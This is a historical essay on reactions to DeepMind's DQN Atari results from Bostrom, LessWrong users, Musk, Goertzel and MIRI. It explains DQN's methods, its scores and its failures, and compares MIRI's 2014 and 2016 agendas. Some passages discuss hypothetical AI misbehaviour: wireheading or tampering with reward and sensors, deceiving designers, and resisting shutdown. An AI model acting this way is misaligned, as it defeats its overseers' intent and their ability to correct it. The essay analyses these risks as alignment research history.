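### Learning systems in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

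In *Superintelligence*, published that July, Bostrom (2014) discussed how an AI far more capable than people might arise and how its makers could control it. He thanked Hassabis, Legg, Tallinn and Elon Musk, among many others, for extensive discussions, so he had unusually good access to DeepMind. But neither his main survey of the state of AI nor his section on reinforcement learning mentions the company or its Atari program.

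The dates probably explain part of this. One of his comparisons of computing power uses the world's fastest supercomputer as of September 2013, three months before the Atari paper, so he may have finished much of the book before there was a result to cite. He also had little need to cite one, since his argument, according to the preface, does not assume that AI is "on the threshold of a big breakthrough".

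A table in the first chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists twelve games, from checkers to Go, and how well computers played each. The program in it most similar to DQN is TD-Gammon, which had reached championship level at backgammon in 1992 by playing against itself. Bostrom noted that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued.

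Bostrom was wary of treating success at games as progress toward general AI. He pointed to chess, where a special-purpose algorithm on a fast computer was enough to play like a grandmaster. He wrote of such a program, "It plays chess; it can do no other." People had once supposed that playing at that level would take a high degree of general intelligence, since a program would have to learn abstract concepts and plan flexibly.

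Each of DeepMind's seven trained networks was narrow in the same way, but the method that trained them is harder to classify. Bostrom thought essentially all AI systems then in use were narrow, but that many contained components that might play a part in a future general AI. A method that could learn seven games from the screen, with almost no changes between games, seems like a good candidate for such a component.

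Bostrom was similarly measured about neural networks. They had helped to revive AI research in the 1990s because they could learn from examples and find patterns nobody had described in advance. One network had learned to distinguish the sonar signals of submarines, mines and sea life better than human experts could. But Bostrom did not want to "elevate them above the many other techniques in machine learning". He saw all these techniques as shortcuts toward an ideal reasoner that makes the best possible use of its information, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. A reader who shared this view could welcome the Atari result as a good shortcut for one type of problem without expecting neural networks to outperform other techniques in general.

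The second chapter is more favourable to DeepMind's approach. Bostrom writes there that a system intended to reach general intelligence would need learning in its core design, an ability to handle uncertainty, and probably a way to extract useful concepts from sensory data. DQN learned everything from experience and had begun to extract such concepts by finding its own visual features. But it couldn't combine concepts in reasoning, which Bostrom thought such a system would probably also need to do.

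He also warned that attempts at general AI might fail almost completely until someone added the last missing component, after which the system could start improving itself. If so, researchers could infer little about how soon that would happen from either repeated failures or a success at Breakout.

Bostrom was more cautious about dates than Legg, whose even-odds date had been 2028. In surveys of several expert groups, the combined median estimate was a 50% chance by 2040, and a 90% chance by 2075, that machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Bostrom thought these medians put too little probability on later dates.

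In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom briefly discusses whether reinforcement learning could give an AI good values, which is the book's strongest connection to DeepMind's work. He argues that the program learns which situations lead to reward, but that this doesn't change its goal. In the Breakout example, DQN learned that moving the paddle left was more useful than it had estimated, but its goal was still to get as much reward as possible.

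Bostrom thought that if such a program came to understand the world well enough, it would probably find a way to give itself the reward directly, which he called wireheading. This differs from the failure in the submarine game, where the program earns its points fairly under a badly chosen rule. A wireheading program would ignore the submarine and change the number in the score counter. A better rule would fix the submarine problem but would not prevent wireheading. DQN could not have wireheaded, since its only actions were joystick moves and it had no model of the computer it ran on.

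The LessWrong commenters who discussed a taped-down reward button in January had found this kind of failure almost comforting, because a program that has all its reward might not defend itself. Bostrom thought designers could still use reinforcement learning inside a safe AI, but only under the control of a motivation system that did not work by maximising reward. Yudkowsky had said much the same in October about fitting learned modules into a Friendly AI.

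Bostrom gives a real example of a badly chosen measure from finance. On 6 May 2010, a large investor used a program to sell many futures contracts. The program sold faster when trading volume was high, because high volume normally meant plenty of buyers. Other programs bought the contracts and traded them rapidly with one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. A trillion dollars temporarily disappeared from the market. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Bostrom stresses that none of these programs was particularly intelligent and that the danger was of a different type from the one in his book. But the case shows that a program following a reasonable rule can end up in a situation its designers didn't expect.

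### Whether deep learning could "go all the way"

LessWrong users discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a weekly online group. The group ran on behalf of MIRI and started on 15 September 2014, according to its announcement, *Superintelligence reading group*. In the third week's post, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Katja Grace (2014) summarised Bostrom's pages on AI and on whole brain emulation (scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer). The post drew 139 comments, slightly more than the main post about Google's purchase.

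MIRI's director, Muehlhauser, commented as lukeprog that the AI section was very short. He said he would have mentioned the hypothesis that most of the human cortex runs a single learning algorithm, the relevance of deep learning, or "the arcade learning environment as a nice test for increasingly general intelligence algorithms". DeepMind had used that software to test its program on Atari games.

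This is better evidence of his view than his February newsletter. By autumn he evidently thought that playing many Atari games was a reasonable measure of progress toward general intelligence, though he could have thought so and still been unimpressed by DeepMind's scores so far. He ended the list with "Or whatever", so he wasn't insisting on this measure.

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist whom Bostrom thanks in the book, replied from the account paulfchristiano. He suggested that Bostrom might have had a reason to avoid such topics, because it is hard to forecast from current experiments. He thought the most interesting question about deep learning was whether it could "go all the way with relatively modest theoretical insight". He asked the same about local search in general, meaning methods that improve a system through many small changes.

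Christiano said the general consensus seemed to him to be "probably not", without saying whose consensus he meant. But he thought the same people would agree that modest insight had been enough in several parts of machine learning over the previous few decades. He said deep learning in 2014 didn't have "too many theoretical insights beyond deep learning in 1999", and he thought something similar had happened in computer game-playing.

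DQN would have been a good example, since its main techniques were about 20 years old. Christiano may have meant DQN when he mentioned games, but he could equally have meant chess.

Bostrom and Christiano drew different lessons from the history of game programs. Bostrom took chess to show that a simple method can master an impressive task without being generally intelligent, while Christiano was more interested in how far simple methods had got. Both could be right, and Bostrom himself thought it tempting to speculate that general reasoning might also turn out to have a surprisingly simple algorithm. The important disagreement is over whether more computing power would be enough for the remaining abilities, such as long-term planning, as it had been for earlier ones, or whether they would need new ideas. The Atari scores could support either answer, since DQN did very well at Breakout and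 badly at games that required planning.

If modest insight is enough, people may get little warning. Christiano wrote that it might be "hard to see the end until we are there". In another comment in the thread, he suggested that AI might surprise people less because progress was sudden than because they had not realised how far they had already come. His reason was that it could be very hard to understand what a nearly human-level system was doing.

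He also linked the question to a longer comment about finding intelligence by imitating evolution on a computer. The comment appears in full on another copy of *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. He took Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed to be about 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a year, though the book's own range went up to 10⁴⁴. Christiano guessed that success might be worth $500 billion, which would buy about 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year, or roughly 10²⁰ operations a second. By these estimates, the project needed 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ times more computing power than that money could buy.

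But Christiano could think of several ways to reduce the computation needed to simulate evolution. The largest reduction would come from a technique similar to backpropagation, the procedure used to train DQN and other deep networks. Suppose a network has a million weights. A search that changes one weight at a time and tests the result needs about a million tests to find which way each should move. Backpropagation works out all the directions together, using about as much computation as a few tests. Christiano thought a similar technique might speed up evolution by a factor of 10¹⁰. Judging each simulated creature in an hour instead of over a lifetime could reduce the computation by another factor of 10⁵, and a better choice of mutations perhaps by a few more factors of ten.

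Together these savings could close most of the gap. Christiano thought there was more than a 1% chance that a clean theoretical understanding of evolution would make the project feasible with 2014 computers, and called this "quite a frightening prospect". He found the prospect of deep learning leading all the way to advanced AI a bit less frightening.

A commenter called leplen objected that his estimate covered only the easy part. Someone would also need to design a series of problems on which general intelligence beats specialised tricks, and nobody knew how to do that. This is also a fair objection to Muehlhauser's test. A set of Atari games favours a general learning method, but each network needs to learn only its own game, so specialised tricks can still win.

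The only direct reply to Christiano's question about deep learning came from a commenter called SteveG, who wrote that many real-world activities "could be re-defined as games with a score". SteveG also asked questions that nobody answered: what such systems could do if people connected them to better robots, whether they could design buildings and interiors, and whether they would first need an accurate simulation of the real world.

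Turning a practical task into a game with points is the most natural way to get from Atari to practical uses, and Russell's argument applies to it directly. If someone turned interior design into a game by awarding points for each piece of furniture that fits in a room, the program would cram in as much furniture as it could. Awarding points for customers' ratings would be better, but the program may then learn to design rooms that look good in photographs.

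The other obstacle is the need for a simulation. DQN made only random moves at first, which is harmless in Breakout but not with a real robot in a kitchen. Karnofsky had raised the need for a perfect simulation in a 2011 discussion with Tallinn. The Atari paper did not resolve this problem, because its program only had to deal with the games.

Elsewhere in the thread, SteveG compared projects that build computer models of neurons and ended the comment with "Deep Mind is yet another thing."

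### Elon Musk's claim about DeepMind

Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave DeepMind much more weight. In November 2014 he wrote in a comment on the website Edge that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast AI was progressing. He called the pace "close to exponential" and thought there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most".

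The comment soon disappeared from the site. According to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, Musk had intended it to be private and a misunderstanding led to its publication. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* quotes him as writing "artificial intelligence" where SlashGear has "artificial general intelligence", but the difference hardly matters because both include his remark that he didn't mean narrow AI. In the LessWrong discussion, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, one user suspected that a crank had sent the comment in Musk's name, but another later cited an article that said it was genuine.

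In an interview that a user posted on LessWrong under the title *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, Musk said he had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, mainly to "keep an eye on what's going on". He had also talked with Bostrom and recommended his book on Twitter. But he can't have got his five-year estimate from the book, since Bostrom thought even the experts' much later dates were probably too confident.

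Outsiders couldn't check the claim, because Musk named no result and said most people couldn't see the progress that worried him. His opinion was worth more than a LessWrong commenter's if he had seen unpublished work, but if he had seen only impressive demonstrations, he may have made the error Bostrom described with chess, of mistaking success at a difficult task for general intelligence.

LessWrong's users were mostly unconvinced. One wondered how Musk would have reacted to EURISKO, a program that won a national naval war game championship in 1981 and 1982 without leading to general AI. Others recalled that Yudkowsky had once made similar mistakes, and had guessed around 2000 that the decisive moment would come between 2008 and 2015. Another user asked how anyone could measure whether knowledge was growing exponentially, since the number of papers is a poor guide.

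A commenter with a technical background in AI thought the remaining obstacles would take longer than five or ten years to overcome. The commenter wrote that nothing from DeepMind would escape onto the internet soon, because its work was "very much grounded" in narrow AI technologies such as machine learning. This assumes that machine learning can't lead to general AI, a question Christiano had left open. Another commenter argued that the most advanced AI of the day was strictly Oracle AI, but DQN was not an Oracle AI.

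Somebody else suggested that Musk had been talking to Legg, who in 2011 had put a 10% chance on human-level AI by 2018. A person who took that forecast seriously could reasonably speak of some risk within five years. Another reader asked what DeepMind was doing and whether Musk's estimate contained new information. Someone replied by pointing to the company's continued work on deep reinforcement learning and to its Neural Turing Machines, networks that can read from and write to a separate memory. Both were public, so they were a reason to look at DeepMind's papers but not to trust Musk's timetable.

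One commenter in the thread went further than Musk and wrote that DeepMind was "very definitely AGI", judging by the range of problems its programs could learn. The commenter argued that if those programs were easy to control, people should conclude that general AI was safer than they had feared, not that it was further away. The argument is weak because DeepMind's programs were not general in the sense that worried Bostrom and Russell. A program that can only move a joystick is easy to control whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is very little evidence of how a system that could deceive its designers or change its own reward would behave.

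## The 2015 Nature paper: a first step or solid engineering?

A LessWrong commenter discussing Musk's November 2014 warning had called DeepMind "very definitely AGI". *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in Nature on 26 February 2015, gave people much better evidence to argue about. In it, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues took the Atari program from 7 games to 49. Legg and Hassabis were among the 19 authors. The team wanted a single algorithm that could develop many different skills, which they called a central goal of general AI that had eluded earlier efforts.

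### Scores on 49 games

DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the games. It passed the team's threshold for human-level play, 75% of a professional games tester's score, on 29. The team used the same architecture, learning algorithm and settings for every game, but again trained a separate network for each one.

The percentages are human-normalised scores, which put random play at 0% and the tester at 100%:

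score = 100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random)

*Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (Daley and Amato, 2021) reprints the raw scores next to those of its own faster version of DQN. In Breakout, random play averaged 1.7 points, the human tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's normalised score is therefore 100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or 1,327%.

The formula subtracts the score from random play because in some games a player earns points by doing almost anything. This can produce odd results when the human tester scored little better than random play. In Video Pinball the tester beat random play by only about 1,000 points, so DQN's score, roughly two and a half times the tester's, converts to 2,539%.

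| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 122% |
| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 10,596 | 78% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 26% |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 328 | 6% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 3% |

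The 29 "human-level" games include six on which DQN scored between 75% and 100% of the human tester's score. It outscored the tester on 23 games, slightly fewer than half of those tested. In *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, Gibney (2015) reported for Nature that the program could beat a professional in more than half of the games, which is wrong by that count.

The tester practiced each game for about two hours and then played it around 20 times with the sound off. DQN trained on the equivalent of 38 days of play per game, about 450 times the tester's practice. But Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) pointed out in the DeepMind blog post *From Pixels to Actions* that a person who sits down to play Breakout already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall.

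DQN also found a strategy in Breakout that looks like foresight. It dug a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball could bounce around behind it and destroy bricks. The network's estimate of future reward rose from about 17 to 21 just before the ball broke through, and passed 23 once it had. DQN had no model of the game, but it had learned from experience that screens with a nearly finished tunnel tend to come before a lot of points.

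### The second network

The main change to the learning method since 2013 was a separate target network. In the original system, the same network produced both the estimates and the targets used to correct them, so each update to the estimates could also shift the targets.

In the earlier Breakout example, the estimate for moving left was 1.5, the best estimate in the next state was 2.0, and the target was 0.99 × 2.0 = 1.98, where 0.99 is the value of γ given in the Nature paper. The two screens look almost the same, so a change to the weights that raises one estimate will probably raise the other too. Suppose each correction raises both by 0.1. After the first correction, the estimate is 1.6 and the target is 0.99 × 2.1 = 2.079, so the error has fallen only from 0.48 to 0.479. If this continued, both estimates would have to rise by 48 points before the error disappeared, although nothing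 in the game had become more valuable.

Mnih and colleagues' remedy was to keep an old copy of the network and calculate the targets from that:

target = r + γ × max Q̂(next state, action)

Here Q̂ is the copy, whose weights stay fixed while the main network learns. The target in the example then stays at 1.98, and five corrections of 0.1 bring the estimate to about the right value. Every 10,000 steps, the program replaces the copy with the current network, which sets new targets. This slows the feedback but doesn't remove it, since the new copy contains whatever errors the main network has picked up. Mnih and colleagues wrote that using the copy made runaway estimates much less likely.

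DeepMind also tested versions of DQN without the target network, without the replay memory, and with a single linear layer in place of the deep network. Each change made the program worse, so the result depended on the target network and replay memory as well as the deep network.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge defeated it

DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, the same as random play. The player has to cross a room full of ladders and hazards to fetch a key before earning any points. Such rewards are called sparse because nearly every move earns nothing.

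DQN discovers what earns points by making random moves until it scores. In Breakout that works quickly, since even a random player breaks a brick or two per game. If a game's first reward required 30 suitable moves in a row, and one random move in three were suitable, a random sequence would succeed with probability (1/3)³⁰, or about one in 200 trillion. DQN made about 50 million decisions in training. Even if each had begun a new attempt, the chance of a single success would have been about one in four million.

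The program has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. Every reward is 0, so every target is 0.99 times another estimate, and the estimates tend to shrink toward zero together. No action then looks better than any other. More training of the same kind hardly helps, because the program still has to hit on the same lucky sequence by chance.

Random play also scored zero on Freeway, in which the player steers a chicken across a busy road, yet DQN slightly outscored the tester. Freeway has a simple solution, though, since a program that mostly presses "up" will eventually get the chicken across.

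Researchers later tried to help DQN get past the first reward. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), a program that began its training games from positions a person had already reached averaged 379 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against 177 for random play. Adding recorded human play to the program's memory gave only 218 points, because even human play contains few steps that earn a reward.

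The Nature paper attributed the failure to planning, and used Montezuma's Revenge as its example of a game that demands long-term strategies. Frostbite seems to be another. AI Impacts' *Atari early*, part of a project that collects forecasts about AI, describes Frostbite as requiring planning to achieve sub-goals. But at least part of the original failure there may have come from poor exploration or bad luck. Daley and Amato's version of DQN, which used the same basic learning rule but gathered experience from several copies of the game at once, reached 60% of the human level on Frostbite, against 6% for the original. Their version still scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Only later programs, such as DeepMind's *Agent57* (2020), learned to play that game above the average human level.

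These failures matter for general AI because many useful tasks have sparse rewards. Somebody who writes a book or builds a bridge doesn't get a point for each correct movement. People manage such tasks partly because they can guess that a key will open a door without having been rewarded for opening one before.

### The argument on LessWrong

LessWrong users discussed the paper within days. They looked at how the program worked, which nobody had done in the main thread about Google's purchase, and argued about network layers and training settings. Some were evidently trying DeepMind's code, because one warned that it would crash unless the game files had the right names.

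In the most enthusiastic comment, a user called the result "an impressive first step towards AGI". The user wrote that Pong and Space Invaders were perhaps not very cerebral, but that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could only play chess, while DeepMind hadn't even needed to adjust its program's settings between games. Gibney's Nature article quoted a similar reaction, that it was "surprising" for one system to learn several games without any tweaking.

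Both of this user's reasons are about generality. Chess is much harder than Pong for a person, so anyone who judged the two programs by difficulty would have preferred Deep Blue. The comparison is slightly unfair to Deep Blue, since each trained DQN network could also play only one game. But DeepMind could reuse its learning method for another game and only had to train a new network, while Deep Blue's programmers would have had to write in new rules and a new way of judging positions.

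Another user complained that in papers claiming to beat humans, the values of the hyperparameters, the settings a programmer must choose, "often seem to appear out of nowhere". Older machine learning methods have a few of these settings, but a deep network can have dozens, and a bad choice can stop it from learning or make its estimates grow out of control. Someone who had looked at DeepMind's code counted only about five. The user who had complained replied that the number of layers and the size and spacing of the filters in each layer were choices too, and that the paper listed 16 more.

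This is a serious objection, because a method that needs a person to retune it for every game isn't very general. But according to the paper, the team picked the settings by an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and then kept them fixed for the other 44, which makes those 44 a reasonable test. DQN reached the 75% level on four of the five tuning games and on 25 of the other 44, or 57%. It did worse on the games not used for tuning, as one would expect, but well enough to show that the settings weren't tailored to a handful of games.

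A user in the thread, apparently the same one who had called the paper a first step, also raised a harder test, which was whether a network could play the same game on a different map without retraining. The Nature paper doesn't include such a test. DeepMind varied the start of each test game by having the program do nothing for a random number of moves, and made it choose a random move 5% of the time, but the levels were the ones it had trained on.

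In July 2015, *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared DQN's results from the usual starting positions with its results from positions that human players had reached. DQN's normalised score fell from 70% to slightly below zero on Asterix and from 43% to 7% on Alien. On Breakout it fell only from 1,327% to 1,149%, and on Assault it rose. The two sets of percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the human and random scores may also change with the starting position. But the large drops suggest that some networks had learned to play well mainly in situations that their own play led to, and they would presumably have done even worse on a new map.

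Yudkowsky had worried about this kind of weakness in 2013, calling it context change. In their comments, the LessWrong users treated it as a question of ability and did not discuss whether such a system would be safe.

Other commenters asked why neural networks had started to work. One thought it amazing that about 500 lines of code could beat people at a range of tasks after 60 years of AI research. Another suspected that the cause was hardware. A third, who seemed to know the field well, agreed but said more data was also a cause. This commenter said the learning algorithms had hardly changed since the mid-1980s, while computers had become many times faster, graphics chips were another 30 to 100 times faster, and the amount of data had grown by several orders of magnitude. For DQN, faster hardware and more data are nearly the same thing, because the program produces its own data by playing,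 and a faster computer lets it play more.

The rest of the exchange shows that a few small ideas had mattered too. One user thought that researchers still had to train deep networks one layer at a time, because the error signal would otherwise shrink to almost nothing on its way back through them. With the older logistic units, each layer multiplies the signal by a slope of at most 0.25 (ignoring the weights), so four hidden layers like DQN's would leave at most 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%, of it. The commenter who had credited hardware and data explained that researchers had largely solved this with the rectifier, which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever the unit is active, so the signal doesn't shrink in this way. DQN used rectifiers in all four hidden layers. The earliest use this commenter could find was in a 2009 paper by Jarrett and others, including Kavukcuoglu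 of DeepMind.

Crediting hardware for the result is little evidence for or against the method's generality. A method that improves whenever computers get faster might be a better route to AGI than one that needs a brilliant new idea at each stage, as long as it doesn't meet an obstacle like Montezuma's Revenge. One commenter, who reached roughly this optimistic conclusion, had once thought Kurzweil a fool for expecting intelligent machines to appear when computing became cheap enough, but now suspected that he might be right. The commenter thought that learning came from a very simple process running in many parallel elements, and predicted that the breakthrough would come from "an anonymous hacker" with a home supercomputer.

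DQN is an odd inspiration for that last prediction, because it came from a large team inside one of the world's richest companies. But repeating the work did become much easier. Daley and Amato trained their version in about nine hours per game on a single 2016 graphics card, and it reached the human-level threshold on 33 of the 49 games, four more than the original.

A good part of the thread was about recognising objects in photographs. A user called Sean_o_h pointed to a new Google system that made fewer errors than people on a standard test. Somebody replied that the human figure everyone cited came from one person, who had trained himself on the categories and still made silly mistakes. The Atari paper's human scores also came from a single tester, though the users didn't apply this criticism to it. Those scores are a rough guide to how hard the games are and have little bearing on how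 general the program is.

### Goertzel's doubts about the domain

Ben Goertzel also thought people were too excited, and explained why in a blog post, *Google DeepMind's new Video Game AI*. He was an unusual sceptic, an AGI developer and critic of MIRI who had no general reason to deny that AGI was possible. However, his OpenCog project combined several kinds of AI, and it would have looked unnecessary if deep reinforcement learning had been enough.

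Goertzel called the program "certainly cool" and an advance on DeepMind's earlier Atari work, but considered it "good solid work in deep reinforcement learning" and not a breakthrough. He mainly argued that simple video games are a very constrained world. Everything that matters is on the screen or in the last few frames, so a program can do well without interpreting the images in any broader context. A method could work there but be hopeless in a large, messy world, where a system has to take account of many things that a game player can ignore.

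He also thought designers could tune a system to a type of game without tuning it to any particular one. The Nature paper contains a good example. Atari consoles could draw only a few moving objects at once, so some games showed certain objects only on every other frame. DeepMind's program took the brighter value of each pixel over two successive frames so that these objects wouldn't disappear. That step is the same for all 49 games but would be pointless almost anywhere else. During training, the program also received the number of lives left, although the paper's abstract mentions only pixels and the score.

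This is a stronger objection than the one about hyperparameters. The results on the 44 games outside the tuning set show that the settings carry over to other Atari games, but Goertzel could accept that and still doubt that the method would work outside Atari. He wanted a system that could learn to handle new domains, not only new games in a domain that people had already prepared for it. Kumaran and Hassabis had claimed much more, calling DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" that could learn many challenging tasks from raw pixels. They also looked forward to asking a Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. Nothing in the Atari results shows that the same method could do that, and planning a trip has no obvious score to learn from.

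Legg's 2011 milestone was a machine that could learn a very wide range of games and transfer its understanding between them. Learning forty-nine games was a big advance on the first part, but the paper made no progress on transfer, since each network still began with random weights. Someone applying Legg's test could reasonably call the paper a step toward AGI and also agree with Goertzel that much was missing.

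Goertzel thought DeepMind's methods were "only a moderate-sized fraction" of what human-level AI would need, but he allowed that the company might have more that it hadn't made public. He was pleased that Google was apparently letting DeepMind do its own research on AGI instead of putting everyone to work on search and advertising. In January 2014, some LessWrong users had hoped that Google would move DeepMind's researchers to that kind of product work.

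### Schmidhuber and the question of who was first

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory had trained Legg, objected to some of the claims in the Nature paper's abstract and pointed to earlier work, including his own group's. In a later report, *On Learning to Think*, Schmidhuber (2015) recalled that in 2013 the group's networks had learned from scratch to drive simulated cars from video input. This counts against the abstract's statement that reinforcement learning had previously worked only where people could design useful features by hand, or where a few numbers gave the program the full situation. DeepMind's paper also built openly on older methods, including Riedmiller's, which the team considered too inefficient for large networks.

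The driving example involves a single kind of task, so it doesn't challenge what had impressed the LessWrong enthusiast, which was that one method with fixed settings had learned dozens of games. The age of a technique also doesn't show how far it can go. Schmidhuber's objection matters more for estimating the speed of progress. If several groups had been getting networks to act on raw video since 2013, the Nature paper was one point on a longer trend, and a reader who didn't know of the earlier work would overestimate how suddenly the field had moved.

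## What MIRI and its readers had revised by 2016

MIRI's staff made few remarks about DeepMind's Atari papers, so their choice of research is better evidence of what they expected. They published a research agenda in December 2014, between the two papers, and a second in July 2016 that assumed future AI would be much more like existing systems.

### The agenda of December 2014

MIRI released its first agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, on 23 December 2014, with a short introduction in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In 2016 it renamed the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to state good goals formally, and how to get the agent to help its programmers correct their mistakes.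 They thought reliability offered the most problems that people could already work on, so much of the agenda is about the theory of reasoning and decisions.

One of its topics is logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes, which no real reasoner does. A person can know how to calculate the trillionth digit of pi and have no idea what it is. A probability of 1/10 that the digit is a 7 seems sensible, but by the ordinary rules the probability has to be 0 or 1. Soares and Fallenstein's own example was a complicated machine in a box that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone with the full blueprint may still not know where the ball will come out. An AI predicting what a program will do is in the same position.

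Another topic is decision theory. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the program treats the copy's move as fixed, defecting always looks one point better. But the copy will make the same move, so the program is really choosing between 2 points and 1. The standard causal method recommends defecting. Soares and Fallenstein thought this method might be good enough to support a smarter-than-human system and still make it act badly.

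The agenda also covers reliable self-modification. An AI that designs a smarter successor can't check in advance everything the successor will do, because then the successor wouldn't be smarter. The AI could instead try to argue that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's is too because it reasons the same way. Results by Gödel and other logicians show that a formal system that argues this way about itself runs into contradictions. MIRI had found partial solutions in simple models.

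Soares and Fallenstein cite no DeepMind paper and never mention neural networks. They come closest when they remark that it is hard to write a rule for recognising cats in pictures, but possible to build a system that learns to recognise them.

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and his supervisor Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that scores an agent by how much reward it can collect in many different environments. Soares and Fallenstein called the measure insightful, but objected that it defines reward in terms of what the agent observes. A very capable agent could then score well by seizing control of its observations, a failure Bostrom called wireheading.

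### Why MIRI did not tie the work to current methods

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems they expected "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" to face. They thought most alignment work would have to wait until somebody had a working design for a smarter-than-human system. MIRI's web page for the agenda gives the same reason, that people knew little about how such systems would work. Solutions to the general problems would help whether these systems arrived in ten years or a hundred.

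They also looked for problems that other researchers were neglecting and that people couldn't safely hand over to an AI. An automated engineer with poor vision could still improve computer vision, but one with a reason to deceive its programmers couldn't be trusted to work out how to prevent such deception.

Soares and Fallenstein's main analogy was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because a chess position doesn't determine the next move the way each step in a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that would search the tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody could run the full search, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to describe a similar ideal for general intelligence.

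A LessWrong commenter who favoured Goertzel's OpenCog project rejected the analogy, pointing out that engineers had needed experiments as well as theory to build long bridges and aircraft. The commenter also argued that the human mind, the only known general intelligence, was a collection of learned and inherited shortcuts with no theory of logical uncertainty behind it, so there might be no ideal solution for the shortcuts to approximate.

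Soares agreed that a prototype would be immensely valuable for thinking about safety, but he didn't think anyone had one. He wrote that modern practical systems were too far from AGI for work on them to have a high chance of being relevant later. He also thought AGI would take more than a bigger database of common sense or "deeper neural networks".

This negative judgment is the most direct one by a MIRI researcher from the period between the two Atari papers, but it isn't about DeepMind in particular. Soares also did not call neural networks a dead end. He told the commenter that adding shortcuts until a system seemed intelligent might succeed, but would be much more likely to produce an unfriendly AI. In the agenda, he and Fallenstein also allowed that systems built from "poorly understood heuristics" might become superintelligent. *MIRI's Approach*, a longer defence of the work, raises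 the same worry about deep neural networks specifically, because researchers were making them more capable without a theory of why they worked.

MIRI therefore had a reason to prefer theory even if deep learning was going to produce AGI. But that preference would be a serious mistake if the theory took 20 years and deep learning produced AGI in 10. How seriously to take that possibility depended on how fast researchers were progressing.

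### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

On 4 May 2016, the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor announced that she, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, who made up half of MIRI's team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on a new agenda. In *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus* (2016), she wrote that recent progress in deep learning suggested that "relatively simple neural-network-inspired approaches can be very powerful and general". The three would therefore investigate what to do if techniques similar to those already in use led to AGI.

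This is almost the reverse of what Soares had told the LessWrong commenter 16 months earlier. Taylor still described MIRI's overall research as agnostic about when AGI would arrive and whether it would resemble existing systems, and she called the new work an "initial inquiry". But MIRI had decided to assign half of its researchers to it.

She also gave the more practical reason that machine learning researchers would find this work easier to connect with their own than MIRI's papers on logical uncertainty, so MIRI could collaborate with them. MIRI could have made the change for that reason alone, without becoming any more confident in neural networks. Personal contact may also have mattered, since Taylor thanked Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt for discussions, and both had argued with Yudkowsky about machine learning in October 2013.

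*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor and colleagues, 2016), published in July, set out the full agenda. Yudkowsky was one of its four authors. The table lists the agenda's eight problems, mostly with examples from the May announcement, and the nearest topic to each in the 2014 agenda.

| Problem in 2016 | What a solution would do | Nearest topic in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity identification | A program that has seen tanks only on cloudy days, and sunny days only without tanks, asks a person about a tank in sunshine | Ambiguity identification |
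| Informed oversight | A program that writes stories also reports whether it copied them | None |
| Human imitation | A program answers questions as a person would | None |
| Conservative concepts | A program that has studied 100 burritos makes ordinary ones, not tiny cheap ones | None |
| Environmental goals | A program puts a strawberry in the room and doesn't just trick its sensors into detecting one | Realistic world-models |
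| Impact measures | A program builds a house without tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials | Low-impact agents |
| Mild optimization | A program stops when it has achieved its goal well enough | None |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A program has no reason to cause or prevent its own shutdown | The shutdown problem |

Half of the problems in MIRI's 2016 agenda closely resemble problems in its earlier one. MIRI's researchers were still worried about systems that pursue the wrong goal or resist correction, but they had changed their picture of those systems. In 2014 they mostly studied ideal reasoners, and in 2016 they also asked how to train a classifier or a reinforcement learner to behave well.

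The strawberry example is a simpler form of their old objection to Legg's measure. If a reinforcement learner gets its reward from a camera image, manipulating the image may be easier than getting a strawberry.

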